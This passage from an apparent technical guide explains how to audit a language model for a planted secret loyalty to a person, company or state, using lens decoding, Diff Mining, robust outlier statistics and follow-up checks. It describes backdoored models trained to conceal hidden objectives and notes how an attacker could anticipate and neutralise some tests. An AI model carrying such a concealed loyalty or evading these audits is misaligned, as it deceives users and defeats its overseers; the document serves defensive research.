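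The other option is to read whichever words have risen most. The raw lists need cleaning first. Petrowitsch and colleagues removed digits, punctuation and words in non-Latin scripts, and merged words that differ only in capitalization, spacing, punctuation or plural endings, which left 72,558 words. An entity audit should keep the non-Latin scripts. In one test in *Diff Mining*, a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes was also more likely to write the Chinese words for baking and cooking. A loyalty to a Chinese or Russian principal could show up in the same way.

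In this invented example, the auditor decodes both models' activations at the last token of a politician's name and picks out five words. The fifth column gives the median difference for the other politicians on the list.

| Word | Reference | Suspect | Difference | Typical politician | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 9.5 | 11.6 | +2.1 | +2.2 | −0.1 |
| trusted | 6.1 | 8.0 | +1.9 | +0.4 | +1.5 |
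| honest | 5.8 | 7.1 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| president | 14.2 | 14.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| corrupt | 7.0 | 5.9 | −1.1 | −0.1 | −1.0 |

"The" rose most, but it rose at every politician's name, probably because fine-tuning changed the model's style. After the typical difference is subtracted, "trusted" and "honest" rise most and "corrupt" falls. "President" hardly changes, so the way the model represents the politician's identity seems unchanged.

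The difference between two words' logits gives their relative odds. In the reference, the logit for "trusted" is 0.9 below the logit for "corrupt", so "trusted" is about 0.4 times as likely. In the suspect, it is 2.1 above, so "trusted" is about 8 times as likely. The odds have risen by a factor of 20, compared with about 1.6 for a typical politician. On a fixed list of these three evaluative words, the politician would score $1.3 - (-1.0) = 2.3$. Whether that is unusual depends on how widely the other politicians' scores vary.

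### Why middle layers read badly

The logit lens works only if a direction in a middle layer already means what it will mean at the output. In the two-dimensional example, the remainder is (0.2, 0.1). Suppose the output layer's row for "distant" is (1, 0) and its row for "trusted" is (0, 1). The lens then scores "distant" at 0.2 and "trusted" at 0.1. But if the later layers rotate every vector by 90 degrees, the change reaches the output as (−0.1, 0.2), which raises "trusted" by 0.2 and lowers "distant" by 0.1. In that case, the lens ranked the wrong word first.

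Petrowitsch and colleagues review earlier work showing that the earlier a layer is, the less its activations resemble the final layer's. The work also shows that the logit lens's word lists are biased towards certain tokens and are unreliable in early layers. On some models, such as BLOOM and OPT, the lens fails entirely. One fix, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer so that its output matches the model's final prediction, but this tends to skip the intermediate steps. If a question asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, someone auditing the model's reasoning wants to find "spider" in the middle layers, but a lens trained on the final prediction tends to give "eight".

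The problem is worse at a name, because the logit lens works well only in the last few layers, where the model is already predicting its next word. After "Emmanuel Macron" that is usually a verb or a comma. The model's associations with the name, and any attitude toward it, are more likely to be in the middle layers.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published a lens that takes the later layers into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace all the layers after layer $\ell$ with one matrix, which holds the average effect of a small change at layer $\ell$ on the final layer:

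$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each coordinate of the final vector at token $t'$ responds to each coordinate of the activation at token $t$. The average runs over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, over all positions $t$ in them, and over the same and all later positions $t'$. Averaging is meant to remove the use that a particular sentence makes of a concept and to keep the general tendency to put it into words. The lens then applies the usual last steps:

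$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The auditor reads a drift by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then decoding the result. In the rotation example, $J_\ell$ is the 90-degree turn, and the lens ranks "trusted" first.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens can reveal words that the model isn't about to write. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens's word lists at the middle layers included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the request nor the answer. This is useful for auditing names because a favourable attitude may not affect the text until several words after the name. But including later positions may matter less than the formula suggests. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the strong effects are concentrated on a token's own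 position and a few specific positions elsewhere, and the rest of the average behaves like noise. The paper's solution is to build the matrix only from the pairs of positions with the strongest effects.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models with planted misbehaviour. The lists contained "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that graded it, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model disposed to write malicious code. A secretly loyal model might produce similar words, but these lists came from prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, so such words are more likely to appear with the audit's decision prompts than with neutral descriptions.

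Ordinary chat training also changes the logit lens word lists. Words for the assistant's reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, begin to appear while the model is still reading the user's message. If the reference is a base model, words about danger may therefore rank higher at the name of every armed group tested, even if no one planted hostility toward those groups.

The lens has one direction per token, so it can't directly represent "national hero" or most surnames. Some newer lenses return strings of several tokens (mischief, 2026, *the logit lens zoo*). The Jacobian lens's lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* also reports that the Jacobian lens doesn't beat the logit lens on that small, older model.

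Building the matrix also takes far more computation than the audit. Each passage requires a separate backward pass for every coordinate of the final vector, to trace effects from the output back to the activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages of up to 128 tokens. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, that is about 1.2 million backward passes over up to about 157 million tokens, while the two models together read 12 million tokens for the audit. But the auditor needs the matrix only for the reference model and can reuse it for every suspect descended from that model. Ready-made matrices also exist for popular open models.

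### The J++ lens

Some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians, and the plain average gives them the same weight as the rest. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, therefore sort the activations at each layer into clusters and compute a separate average for each. The J++ lens is a weighted sum of these averages. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe, there are eight clusters:

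$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that the learned weights $w_{\ell,i}$ mostly discard clusters that produce poor lists. Ayonrinde and Lindsey also filter out spurious tokens and change the backward pass using a method from *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers*, which keeps noise from growing through each layer's normalisations and gates. The changed pass still gives one matrix per layer, so the auditor can use that matrix in place of $J_\ell$.

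In tests that Ayonrinde and Lindsey present as preliminary, the J++ lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the Jacobian lens did. They fitted the weights on questions with such a step. For the question "How many chambers does the organ that pumps blood have?", for example, the lens should show "heart". An attitude to a politician is a different kind of content, so a cluster that is useless for "heart" could be useful for "honest". When Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded activation differences in backdoored models, both Jacobian lenses gave mixed results compared with the logit lens.

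Researchers can change a model's behaviour by intervening along the word directions of the Jacobian lenses, an advantage that the logit lens and the tuned lens largely lack, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If "trusted" has risen at a flagged name, the auditor can add the direction for "trusted" at an ordinary politician's name in the reference model and see whether the model's answers become more favourable.

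### Comparing the next word directly

The simplest method avoids the middle layers altogether. The auditor gives both models an unfinished sentence such as "Emmanuel Macron is" and compares their scores for the next word. All the layers have then done their work, so there is no need to assume anything about directions. The change in the odds between a favourable word $v$ and an unfavourable word $u$ is, on a logarithmic scale,

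$$\left[\ell_S(v) - \ell_S(u)\right] - \left[\ell_R(v) - \ell_R(u)\right]$$

where $\ell_S$ and $\ell_R$ are the two models' logits at the end of the stem.

After "is", the most likely words are "a", "the" and "not", and adjectives get little probability. Stems that call for an adjective, such as "Most people who have dealt with Emmanuel Macron describe him as", work better. As with the audit's prompts, the auditor needs several stems that fit every type of entity. Ten stems of ten tokens for 5,000 entities come to one million tokens for the two models, a twelfth of what the main audit uses.

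This comparison doesn't require the models' weights, so an outsider may be able to run it. *Diff Mining* points out that some companies' services return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. But they often return only the top few, and "trusted" will rarely be among the five most likely words after "is".

An attacker can easily anticipate this test. Completing "X is" resembles asking the model for its opinion of X, so an attacker who trained the model to answer such questions neutrally will probably have made the completion neutral too. A loyalty that appears only when a decision affects the principal might also not change the adjectives.

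### Counting the words that fine-tuning raises

The method called Diff Mining, published in August 2026, also compares next-word scores, but on text that has nothing to do with the suspected subject. Both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web documents, which gives 30,000 positions. At position $x$, the change for word $v$ is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_S^v(x) - \ell_R^v(x)$$

The auditor lists the 100 words with the largest increases at each position, then keeps the 100 words that appear on the most lists.

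Counting mattered because simply averaging the differences gave noisy or empty results on most of the test models. In the model trained on false facts about cakes, the score for "cake" rose consistently, increasing at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by 2.94 on average, even though the web documents weren't about baking. The score for "Applied", a word with no obvious connection to cakes, rose at 20,179 positions, by 0.67 on average.

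The main test compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens of Minder and colleagues, which loses its signal when the training data also contains unrelated text. The test models were versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned the cake facts from data containing up to twice as much unrelated text as relevant text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant words. A GPT-5 agent also described the training more accurately when given Diff Mining's list than when given the lens's results. The agent's result is the better guide for auditors, because the model that judged the words' relevance had been told what the training was about. Both results come from one planted subject in one small model.

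A second test used a much larger model with a hidden objective, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what the systems that grade AI answers favour, such as recipes with chocolate, and had then trained it to conceal them. Not all the human teams that tried to uncover these biases in a game succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. A single run of Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" was in the top 100 at 12.5% of positions, and "Kotlin", a programming language from one of the biases, at 14.9%.

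The words that appeared depended on the text the models read. One planted belief was that graders like colour words in Spanish answers, and colour words appeared when the models read text in several languages. A belief about writing probabilities as odds appeared when they read maths problems. This is encouraging for an entity audit, since sentences that name the principal should similarly bring out a preference about the principal.

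To adapt the counting to names, an auditor can take each entity, note the 100 words that rise most on each of the 40 prompts, count how often each word appears, and subtract that word's typical count for other entities. Nobody seems to have tested this version. The auditor can also run Diff Mining on generic text, which takes little compute and catches cases where fine-tuning has pushed the model towards the principal everywhere. Subtracting the common shift would hide those cases.

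If a fine-tune has taught a model several things at once, non-negative matrix factorisation can separate them by grouping words whose scores tend to rise at the same positions. In a model trained on false facts about cakes and Python code, one group held baking words in English and Chinese, another held words such as "Script" and "Code", and a third held fragments in capitals from the headings of the training documents. In an entity audit, this method could separate words associated with a principal from the vocabulary of general chat training.

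### What the words can establish

A list of words is most informative when the planted change is about a topic with its own name, such as cakes, cats or chocolate, because that name rises in the list. A favourable or unfavourable attitude often has no single word for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to take a negative view of Elon Musk, and they had to look for any of 12 words, including "reckless", "erratic" and "promises". They chose these words by comparing the model's answers about Musk with those of a matched control, which is possible only for someone who already suspects that the change involves Musk. An auditor who saw "promises" on a list would probably not take it as criticism, but it was there because the model kept accusing Musk of breaking promises.

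Words also rise for reasons unrelated to any aim. Mixing ordinary web text into the cake model's training often raised pornographic words. In the list from the 70-billion-parameter model, "for", "in" and "to" appeared about as often as "calcium" and "sodium", which came from a planted bias about chemical elements. When Petrowitsch and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to decode differences between two models' weights, the same unrelated words rose in many layers. An entity audit can remove much of this noise by subtracting the changes found at other names, but this doesn't remove words that rise at one name for an innocent reason. Training on a year of reporting about a bribery trial will raise "corrupt" at the defendant's name, and training on coverage of the acquittal may raise "honest".

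The person reading the lists can also introduce error, because with 20 words for each of 5,000 entities, somebody will find a list that seems meaningful even if it isn't. To guard against this, the auditor can remove the names, mix the flagged entity's list with those of 19 similar entities, and ask a person or model that doesn't know which is which to pick the list that suggests favouritism. If that reader can't pick out the flagged entity's list, the words have added nothing to what the distance already showed.

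## Finding the entity that stands out

The auditor now has a distance, an approval score and a word score for each of 5,000 names. There is no outside scale for judging these numbers, and no theory predicts how large they should be for a planted preference. A drift of 8% of an activation's length might be large after light fine-tuning and trivial after a year of further training. The auditor can, however, compare each of a name's scores with the spread of that score over all the other names.

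### Measuring the spread

The usual tool for this is the z-score, which subtracts the mean of all scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation. Outliers distort it because they affect both the mean and the standard deviation. In a group of $n$ names, no z-score can exceed $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$. For ten names the limit is 2.85, so an auditor who flags only scores above 3 would never flag anything, however far one name had moved.

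In a list of 5,000 names, groups of names can distort the z-scores, as they could distort the common shift. Suppose 4,900 ordinary scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a year of news has pushed the other 100 names to a score of 10. The overall mean rises to 0.2 and the standard deviation to 1.7, so a principal with a score of 5 gets a z-score of only 2.8.

The robust z-score uses medians instead. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the scores from their own median:

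$$z(e) = \frac{x(e) - \operatorname{median}(x)}{1.4826 \times \operatorname{MAD}(x)}$$

In a normal distribution, half the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 (1/0.6745) gives an estimate of the standard deviation. In the example, the 100 names in the news barely change the median or the MAD, and the principal scores 4.9.

*Neural Cleanse*, the defence for image classifiers, applies the same formula to the smallest image change needed to produce each label. It flags a label if its change is unusually small and its score is above 2. In tests on six backdoored classifiers, the most extreme label always scored above 3, while no label in the clean versions scored above 2. But on a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor as well as the backdoored one.

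The paper treats any score beyond 2 as more than 95% likely to be an outlier, which confuses the chance that an ordinary value lies that far out with the chance that a value that far out is ordinary. About 2.3% of ordinary values lie beyond 2 on each side, so about 114 of 5,000 names would score above 2 by chance. If one principal is among the 5,000, a name that scores above 2 has less than a 1% chance of being that principal. The same calculation for 1,283 labels gives 29 false alarms, close to the 23 that occurred. Chance may not fully explain those 23, since the clean version of the same classifier produced none.

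### The price of testing thousands of names

The highest of many scores is high even when no preference was planted. The table gives the average highest score when the names' scores follow a normal distribution, and the score a name needs to be flagged if the auditor wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole audit.

| Names tested | Average highest score | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
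| 25 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 200 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 2,000 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The last column comes from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the tolerated error rate by the number of tests. With 5,000 names, each name is tested at a threshold of 0.05/5,000 = 0.00001, which corresponds to a score of about 4.26 when only high scores count. The correction is valid even if the names' scores are correlated.

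Testing 5,000 names instead of 25 raises the threshold by only 1.4 because the tail of a normal distribution thins out quickly. Real scores have heavier tails, because fine-tuning changes the representations of some names more than others, and because a distance can't fall below zero but can grow without limit. If the scores followed Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve, the highest of 5,000 would typically reach a robust z-score of about 8. Taking the logarithm of the distances before computing the scores usually shortens the upper tail, and linguists who measure changes in word meaning do this routinely.

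Using ranks avoids any assumption about the curve, but it limits how small the p-value can be. If nobody has planted anything and the names are otherwise comparable, each name has a 1 in 5,000 chance of coming first, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.0002, which is twenty times the Bonferroni threshold. Every model also has a top entity, so an auditor who notices a name only because it came first has learned nothing from its rank.

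Ranks are more useful for suspects chosen in advance. Each of the 25 high-priority names from the earlier estimate needs a p-value of 0.002 or less, so it passes if no more than eight of the 4,975 remaining names score above it. With 2,000 suspects, the threshold drops to 0.000025, and the auditor would need about 40,000 ordinary names for any suspect to reach it. The test also assumes that suspects resemble the ordinary names in everything except loyalty. Presidents and chief executives also differ in fame, which is a reason to compare them with people of similar fame.

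In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) ran something close to an entity search, but over thousands of words. They told a "teacher" model to love an animal or a colour, had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" on the numbers alone. Students pick up the teacher's favourite this way, an effect called subliminal learning. To find the favourite, they scored 12,688 English words by how strongly the change in the student's weights writes along each word's direction. The right word ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them.

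Some word also came first for students whose teachers had no favourite. So Amjith and colleagues trained ten such neutral students and measured how many standard deviations each word's score lay from its average across them. The largest of these values, used as the student's detection score, perfectly separated 54 students with a favourite from the neutral ones. An entity auditor with several harmless fine-tunes, or a matched control, can likewise measure how much each name moves when nobody has planted a preference. However, animals and colours are easier targets than politicians, and the number sequences taught the students nothing else that could have changed their weights.

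The Bonferroni correction guards against a single false alarm, which makes it strict. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged names. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with

$$\frac{k}{5{,}000}\,q$$

where $q$ is the tolerated share. The auditor finds the last p-value below its limit and flags that name and every name before it. With $q$ at 10%, the first four limits are 0.00002, 0.00004, 0.00006 and 0.00008. If the four smallest p-values are 0.000004, 0.00003, 0.00005 and 0.0003, the procedure flags three names, while Bonferroni at 5% flags only one.

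This suits a first screen, because running behavioural tests on three names takes little more work than testing one. When nobody has planted a preference, every flagged name is a false alarm, and with $q$ at 10%, up to one clean audit in ten will still flag at least one name. Both methods use p-values, so both will flag too many names if the p-values are computed from a normal curve when the tail is heavy.

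### What fresh prompts can and can't show

A name may also come first because of one odd prompt. To test for this, the auditor draws 40 prompts at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping the proportions of the three kinds, and then recomputes every name's score. The auditor has to use the same draw for all names, or the comparison would be unfair. If a name comes first in 950 of 1,000 draws, its rank doesn't depend on a few prompts.

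Resampling doesn't measure the effect of quirks of the name itself, since they recur in every draw. For the same reason, a t-test on one entity's 40 prompts doesn't help here. It tests whether the name's representation has moved at all, and ordinary fine-tuning moves the representation of nearly every name.

The auditor has to correct for 5,000 tests, even after picking the top 20 names on one half of the prompts and testing only those 20 on the other half. Correcting for only 20 tests would lower the Bonferroni threshold from 4.26 to 2.8, which would work if the prompts caused all the differences between names. But ordinary names differ in how far they move, and a name that ranked high for that reason in the first half will rank high in the second too.

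New prompts do correct the exaggeration that comes from picking the highest-scoring name. In the earlier example, 40 prompts gave a reliability of 0.80, so an ordinary name that scored 5.1 on one set would score about 4 on a new set, on average.

### Why rare names may drift more

When linguists rank words by how far their vectors have moved between two periods, the words at the top haven't always changed in meaning. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, William Hamilton, Jure Leskovec and Dan Jurafsky built vectors in three ways and, for each, inspected the ten English words that had moved furthest between the 1900s and the 1990s. Seven of the ten had really changed in meaning with the best method, but only four and one with the others. "Special", "cover" and "romance" made the lists because the scanned fiction books sometimes had advertisements on their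 covers.

The same paper proposed two laws, based on books in four languages covering up to two centuries. Rare words change faster than common ones, with the rate following a negative power of frequency. Among words of equal frequency, those with more senses change faster. An entity auditor might expect the same pattern among names, with obscure people drifting more than famous ones, and ambiguous names like "Georgia" or "Oxford" drifting more than names that refer to only one thing.

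In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) then tested whether the first law reflected a fact about language or an artifact of the measurement. They took English fiction from 1900 to 1999 and made a second copy with the text shuffled between decades, so that no word could change its meaning from one decade to the next. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was still −0.747 in the shuffled text, against −0.748 in the real text. Frequency accounted for 67% of the variation in change scores in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text, so at most a small part of the effect was real.

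They also proved why unchanged words seem to move. Let $x$ and $y$ be two vectors for the same word, each of length 1, computed from two independent samples of the same text. The squared distance between them is $2 - 2\,x \cdot y$, which is twice their cosine distance. On average it also equals twice the sum of the coordinates' variances. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{cosine distance}\right] = \sum_i \operatorname{Var}(x_i)$$

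and the average distance is never zero as long as there is any sampling noise. Rare words have noisier vectors, so they seem to change more. For vectors that simply count neighbouring words, Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the apparent change falls as frequency rises.

Hamilton and colleagues saw part of this danger and avoided one type of vector for their laws because it makes frequent words look stable whether or not their meaning changes. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) still described the existence of such laws as an open question.

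Not all of this carries over to an entity audit, because every name appears in the same 40 sentences and the auditor measures rare names from as much text as common ones. But there are other reasons to expect rare names to drift more. The results of Morand and colleagues suggest that the activations of rare names are less firmly fixed, and chat training can move unfamiliar names together. If the activations of rare names also depend more on the wording of a sentence, prompt noise will lengthen their drift as in the proof. Nobody seems to have measured how entity drift depends on frequency, so the auditor has to estimate it from the names on the list.

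### Comparing each name with similar names

The following example is invented. Over all 5,000 entities, the median drift is 0.080 and the MAD is 0.010. A well-known company has a drift of 0.155 and an obscure politician one of 0.150. The company's robust z-score is

$$\frac{0.155 - 0.080}{1.4826 \times 0.010} = 5.1$$

and the politician's is 4.7. Both are above 4.26, so an auditor who stopped here would report two names. The auditor then repeats the calculation, comparing each of them only with entities that occur about as often in a large public collection of text.

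| | Company | Politician |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 0.155 | 0.150 |
| Score against all entities | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Median drift at similar frequency | 0.078 | 0.120 |
| MAD at similar frequency | 0.009 | 0.012 |
| Score against similar entities | 5.8 | 1.7 |

Obscure names drift a lot in this model, and the politician's drift does not stand out among them. If scores were normally distributed, about 230 of 5,000 names would score 1.7 or more. The company's score has risen because names as common as this one usually drift less, and their drift varies less.

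Even a score of 5.8 isn't conclusive, because about four ordinary names in 5,000 would score higher under the heavy-tailed curve mentioned above. The auditor should look at the scores just below the top. If they are 3.9, 3.7 and 3.6, the company stands out. If they are 5.6, 5.3 and 5.2, it is only the highest-scoring name in a long tail.

Comparing names within groups, or stratifying, requires large enough groups. The MAD of 200 names has a standard error of about 8%, so a true score of 5 would typically come out between 4.6 and 5.4. With 20 names the standard error is 26%, and the same name could easily score 4 or nearly 7. A president's score would therefore be unreliable if the group were only the 20 most powerful heads of state, even though they seem like the ideal comparison.

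Regression makes better use of the list because every name helps to estimate the trend. The auditor fits

$$\log x(e) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log f(e) + \beta_2\, k(e) + \gamma_{\text{type}(e)} + \varepsilon(e)$$

where $f(e)$ is how often the name occurs in the public collection, $k(e)$ is its number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is a separate constant for people, companies, states and movements. The remainder $\varepsilon(e)$ is the drift that these properties don't predict, and its robust z-score replaces the original one. In the example, rare names vary more as well as drifting more, so a single MAD for all the remainders would still exaggerate the scores of obscure politicians. The auditor can instead divide each remainder by a MAD computed from the 200 names closest in frequency. The fit itself should be a robust one, for instance one that minimises absolute errors, so that a few extreme names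 don't bend the line.

*How COVID-19 Is Changing Our Language* (2021) compared ordinary tweets with tweets about the pandemic. Words that were common in the ordinary tweets changed less, as the first law predicts, but words that were common in the pandemic tweets changed more. By analogy, an entity that the fine-tuning data mentions constantly will probably drift a long way, whether the mentions come from news reports or an attacker's documents.

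An auditor who can count names in the suspect model's fine-tuning data should therefore keep those counts out of the regression. If an attacker's documents mention the principal thousands of times, adjusting for those counts would make the resulting drift look normal for such a frequent name and remove the signal the auditor is looking for. Counts from public text, collected independently of the suspect model, avoid this risk.

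### Combining drift, attitude and words

Each name now has a robust z-score for its distance, another for the change in approval and a third for the change in evaluative words. The three aren't separate witnesses, since the auditor computes both the probe score and the word score from the same drift vector. Suppose that the company scores 5.8, 3.0 and 2.5. If the scores were independent, the auditor could add them and divide by $\sqrt{3}$, which gives 6.5. The correct divisor depends on the correlations $\rho$ between the scores:

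$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + z_3}{\sqrt{3 + 2(\rho_{12} + \rho_{13} + \rho_{23})}}$$

If all three correlations are 0.5, $Z$ is 4.6. The auditor can estimate the correlations from the ordinary names, preferably using ranks so that a few extreme names don't determine them.

The combined score is lower than the 5.8 for distance alone. Averaging hurts when one score carries most of the signal, though it helps when every score carries some. EleutherAI saw this effect in a related task. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained certain names and by an unreliable rule when it contained others. Detectors had to recognise the unreliable mode after seeing only examples of the correct one. Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUC of 0.87 on the activations and 0.81 on estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. Merging the two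 kinds of data gave 0.85, and averaging the two scores gave 0.84.

Mahalanobis distance accounts for correlations between scores, but it gives a higher value when positively correlated scores disagree. With correlations of 0.5, the company's three scores give a distance of 5.8. An entity with scores of 5.8, 0 and 0 gets 7.1, because a large movement without the usual change in approval and words is a rarer combination. The second entity is more unusual statistically but a worse candidate for a planted preference.

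Merging ranks across layers can also mislead. Petrowitsch and colleagues merged ranked word lists from 24 layers by giving each word $1/(60 + r)$ points for rank $r$ in each layer and summing the points. A word ranked eleventh in every layer therefore beats a word ranked first in a single layer. In a model trained to bring up whales, one method ranked a whale word seventh in the median layer but only 43rd in the merged list, because fragments such as "s" and "for" ranked high in many layers. Rare names could accumulate points the same way in an entity audit, so the adjustment for frequency has to come before merging.

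The simplest rule is to flag a name if any of its three scores passes a stricter threshold. Three scores for 5,000 names make 15,000 tests, which raises the Bonferroni threshold from 4.26 to 4.50. This increase is small, and the rule can catch a principal that moves towards approval without moving far. The company passes on distance alone. Its approval and word scores are too low to pass separately, but they show that it moved in a favourable direction.

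If the auditor gives each entity the highest score among its aliases, entities with more aliases will tend to score higher. For example, the best of five ordinary scores averages about 1.2 instead of 0. Petrowitsch and colleagues note the same problem in their comparison, where some hidden behaviours had one target word and others had fifteen. The auditor can avoid it by scoring each entity under its most common full name, and can use the aliases later to check names already flagged.

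### When related names move together

The top of the list often contains several related names, such as a president, the president's party and the state broadcaster. A planted preference can cause this, because models represent related entities in overlapping ways. In Lamerton and Roger's model trained without refusals, the loyalty spread to similar politicians. When Petrowitsch and colleagues examined their Musk model, other billionaires and Musk's companies also appeared alongside his name.

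The name with the highest score in such a cluster may not be the principal. In the experiments of Amjith and colleagues, "kitten" came first for students of cat-loving teachers, and "turquoise" came first for one teal student. When they ranked the animals and colours by how much more probable the student's answers had become, near neighbours ranked even higher. "Hawk" gained more than "eagle" for eagle students, and "scarlet" more than "crimson" for crimson ones. By this measure, the right answer came first for only 5 of 30 students but was in the top three for 18. An auditor should therefore pass on the whole cluster for checking, not just its top name.

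Planted attitudes don't always spread to other entities. In *VISTA* (2026), researchers fine-tuned image question-answering models to be negative about one entity at a time. For one model, the share of negative answers about the chosen entity rose from 7% to 85% on average, and the model brought up crashes and cost-cutting when asked about a photograph of a Boeing factory. Answers about the four other entities in the study didn't change. The study measured answers rather than activations, but its results mean that a single name standing out is as consistent with a planted preference as a cluster of names.

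The auditor can look at the directions of the drift vectors to find out whether a cluster reflects one change or several. Amjith and colleagues used a procedure suited to this on students of teachers that hated an animal or colour. The top-scoring word for all 19 students was "disgusting", which hid what the teacher hated. They removed that word's direction from every other word's, scored the words again, and repeated this for 20 words. The hated animal or colour then turned up for 10 of the 19 students, compared with four in a single ranking.

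For entities, the auditor takes the drift remainder $r$ of the top name, scales it to length 1 to get $u$, and removes that direction from every other name's remainder:

$$r'(e) = r(e) - \left(r(e) \cdot u\right) u$$

Suppose the top company's remainder is (0.2, 0.1), and a subsidiary's is (0.16, 0.10), with length 0.19. After removing the part that lies along the top company's remainder, the subsidiary's has a length of only 0.02, so the subsidiary shares almost all of its change with its parent company. An unrelated politician with the remainder (−0.12, 0.16) keeps nearly all of its length of 0.20, so that change needs a separate explanation. The calculation is symmetrical, so if the auditor had started with the subsidiary, the parent company's remainder would have almost vanished instead. The procedure therefore counts the separate changes in a list but doesn't identify which member of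 a cluster caused one.

Small movements in many related names can also be significant when no single one is. A model loyal to a state might treat its president, ministries, state companies and news agencies each a little more favourably. If ten such names each score 2.5, none comes near 4.26. Their average has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

for $n$ names with a correlation of $\rho$ between each pair. With ten names and a correlation of 0.3, this is 0.61, and the group as a whole scores 4.1. Treating the names as independent would have given 7.9. If the auditor wrote down 300 groups before seeing any scores, the threshold for a group is 3.6, so this one passes. Groups put together afterwards from names that happened to score high would prove nothing, since 5,000 names allow an enormous number of groups.

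Ordinary training produces clusters too, probably more often than attackers do. For example, a model trained on more Portuguese text will represent Brazilian politicians and companies differently. The entities in a cluster give some indication of its cause. If all of a country's banks have moved, including fierce competitors, a change in the training data is the likelier cause. If one bank has moved together with its owner, its subsidiaries and a politician it finances, but its competitors have not, the pattern fits somebody's interests and deserves the closer examination described next.

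## Checking a flagged entity before reporting it

Suppose the company flagged in the last example is called Halvern Foods, an invented name. It scored 5.8 against names of similar frequency, with smaller rises in approval and favourable words. Ordinary training can also produce a score like that, and wrongly naming a real company as a model's hidden principal would badly harm the company. So the auditor first looks for innocent causes and then tests whether the suspect model treats Halvern differently.

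### Innocent reasons for a large change

Recent news is probably the most common reason for the drift. The auditor can ask both models about recent events, such as the opening of a Halvern factory or a court case. News is the likely cause if only the suspect model can answer correctly, the drift decodes into words about those events, and the representations of competitors in the same stories have also shifted.

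A corrected error is harder to recognise. Suppose the reference model produces the false claim that Halvern once poisoned its customers, and the developer has trained this error out of the suspect model. The suspect model's representation of Halvern alone then shows more approval and a weaker association with words like "poison", much as it would after an attack. But the two models will give different answers about that claim, and the suspect model shouldn't favour Halvern in decisions where the claim is irrelevant.

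A safety rule can single out one person. After a legal complaint, a developer might train a model to say nothing about a private individual. The model will then refuse requests that would help this person as readily as requests that would hurt them, and refusal words will become more prominent at the person's name.

Customers also fine-tune models. If Halvern built its shopping assistant on the suspect model, it would probably train the assistant to recommend Halvern's products. Measuring activations can't distinguish this from a secret loyalty, because the difference is whether anyone disclosed it, so the auditor has to ask the customer and read the product's documentation. Permission to recommend Halvern's products wouldn't explain why the model also softens news reports about Halvern's accounts.

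A model may also favour the company that made it, as Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave a model a list of good and bad words and had it write one of two names beside each. When the system prompt identified GPT-4o as ChatGPT, 98% of its pairings on average favoured OpenAI over Google. When the prompt identified it as a competing model, the figure was 10%. A model told that it was "Kingo", a fictional model, preferred Kingo's fictional maker.

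The pattern was weaker for chief executives, whose fame also mattered. GPT-4o preferred Google's Sundar Pichai to OpenAI's Sam Altman under both identities, though less strongly when it was told it was ChatGPT. The preference also affected judgements with consequences, such as ratings of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots. In 20 of 24 tests, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option linked to the identity they had been given.

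When the flagged entity is the developer or its chief executive, the auditor can repeat the measurements with a system prompt that attributes the model to another company. Ordinary self-preference should move to that company, while a planted loyalty should mostly stay with the original entity. A partial drop is ambiguous, because the attacker's training data may have included the usual system prompt, and a planted loyalty could weaken without it.

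### New prompts and other names

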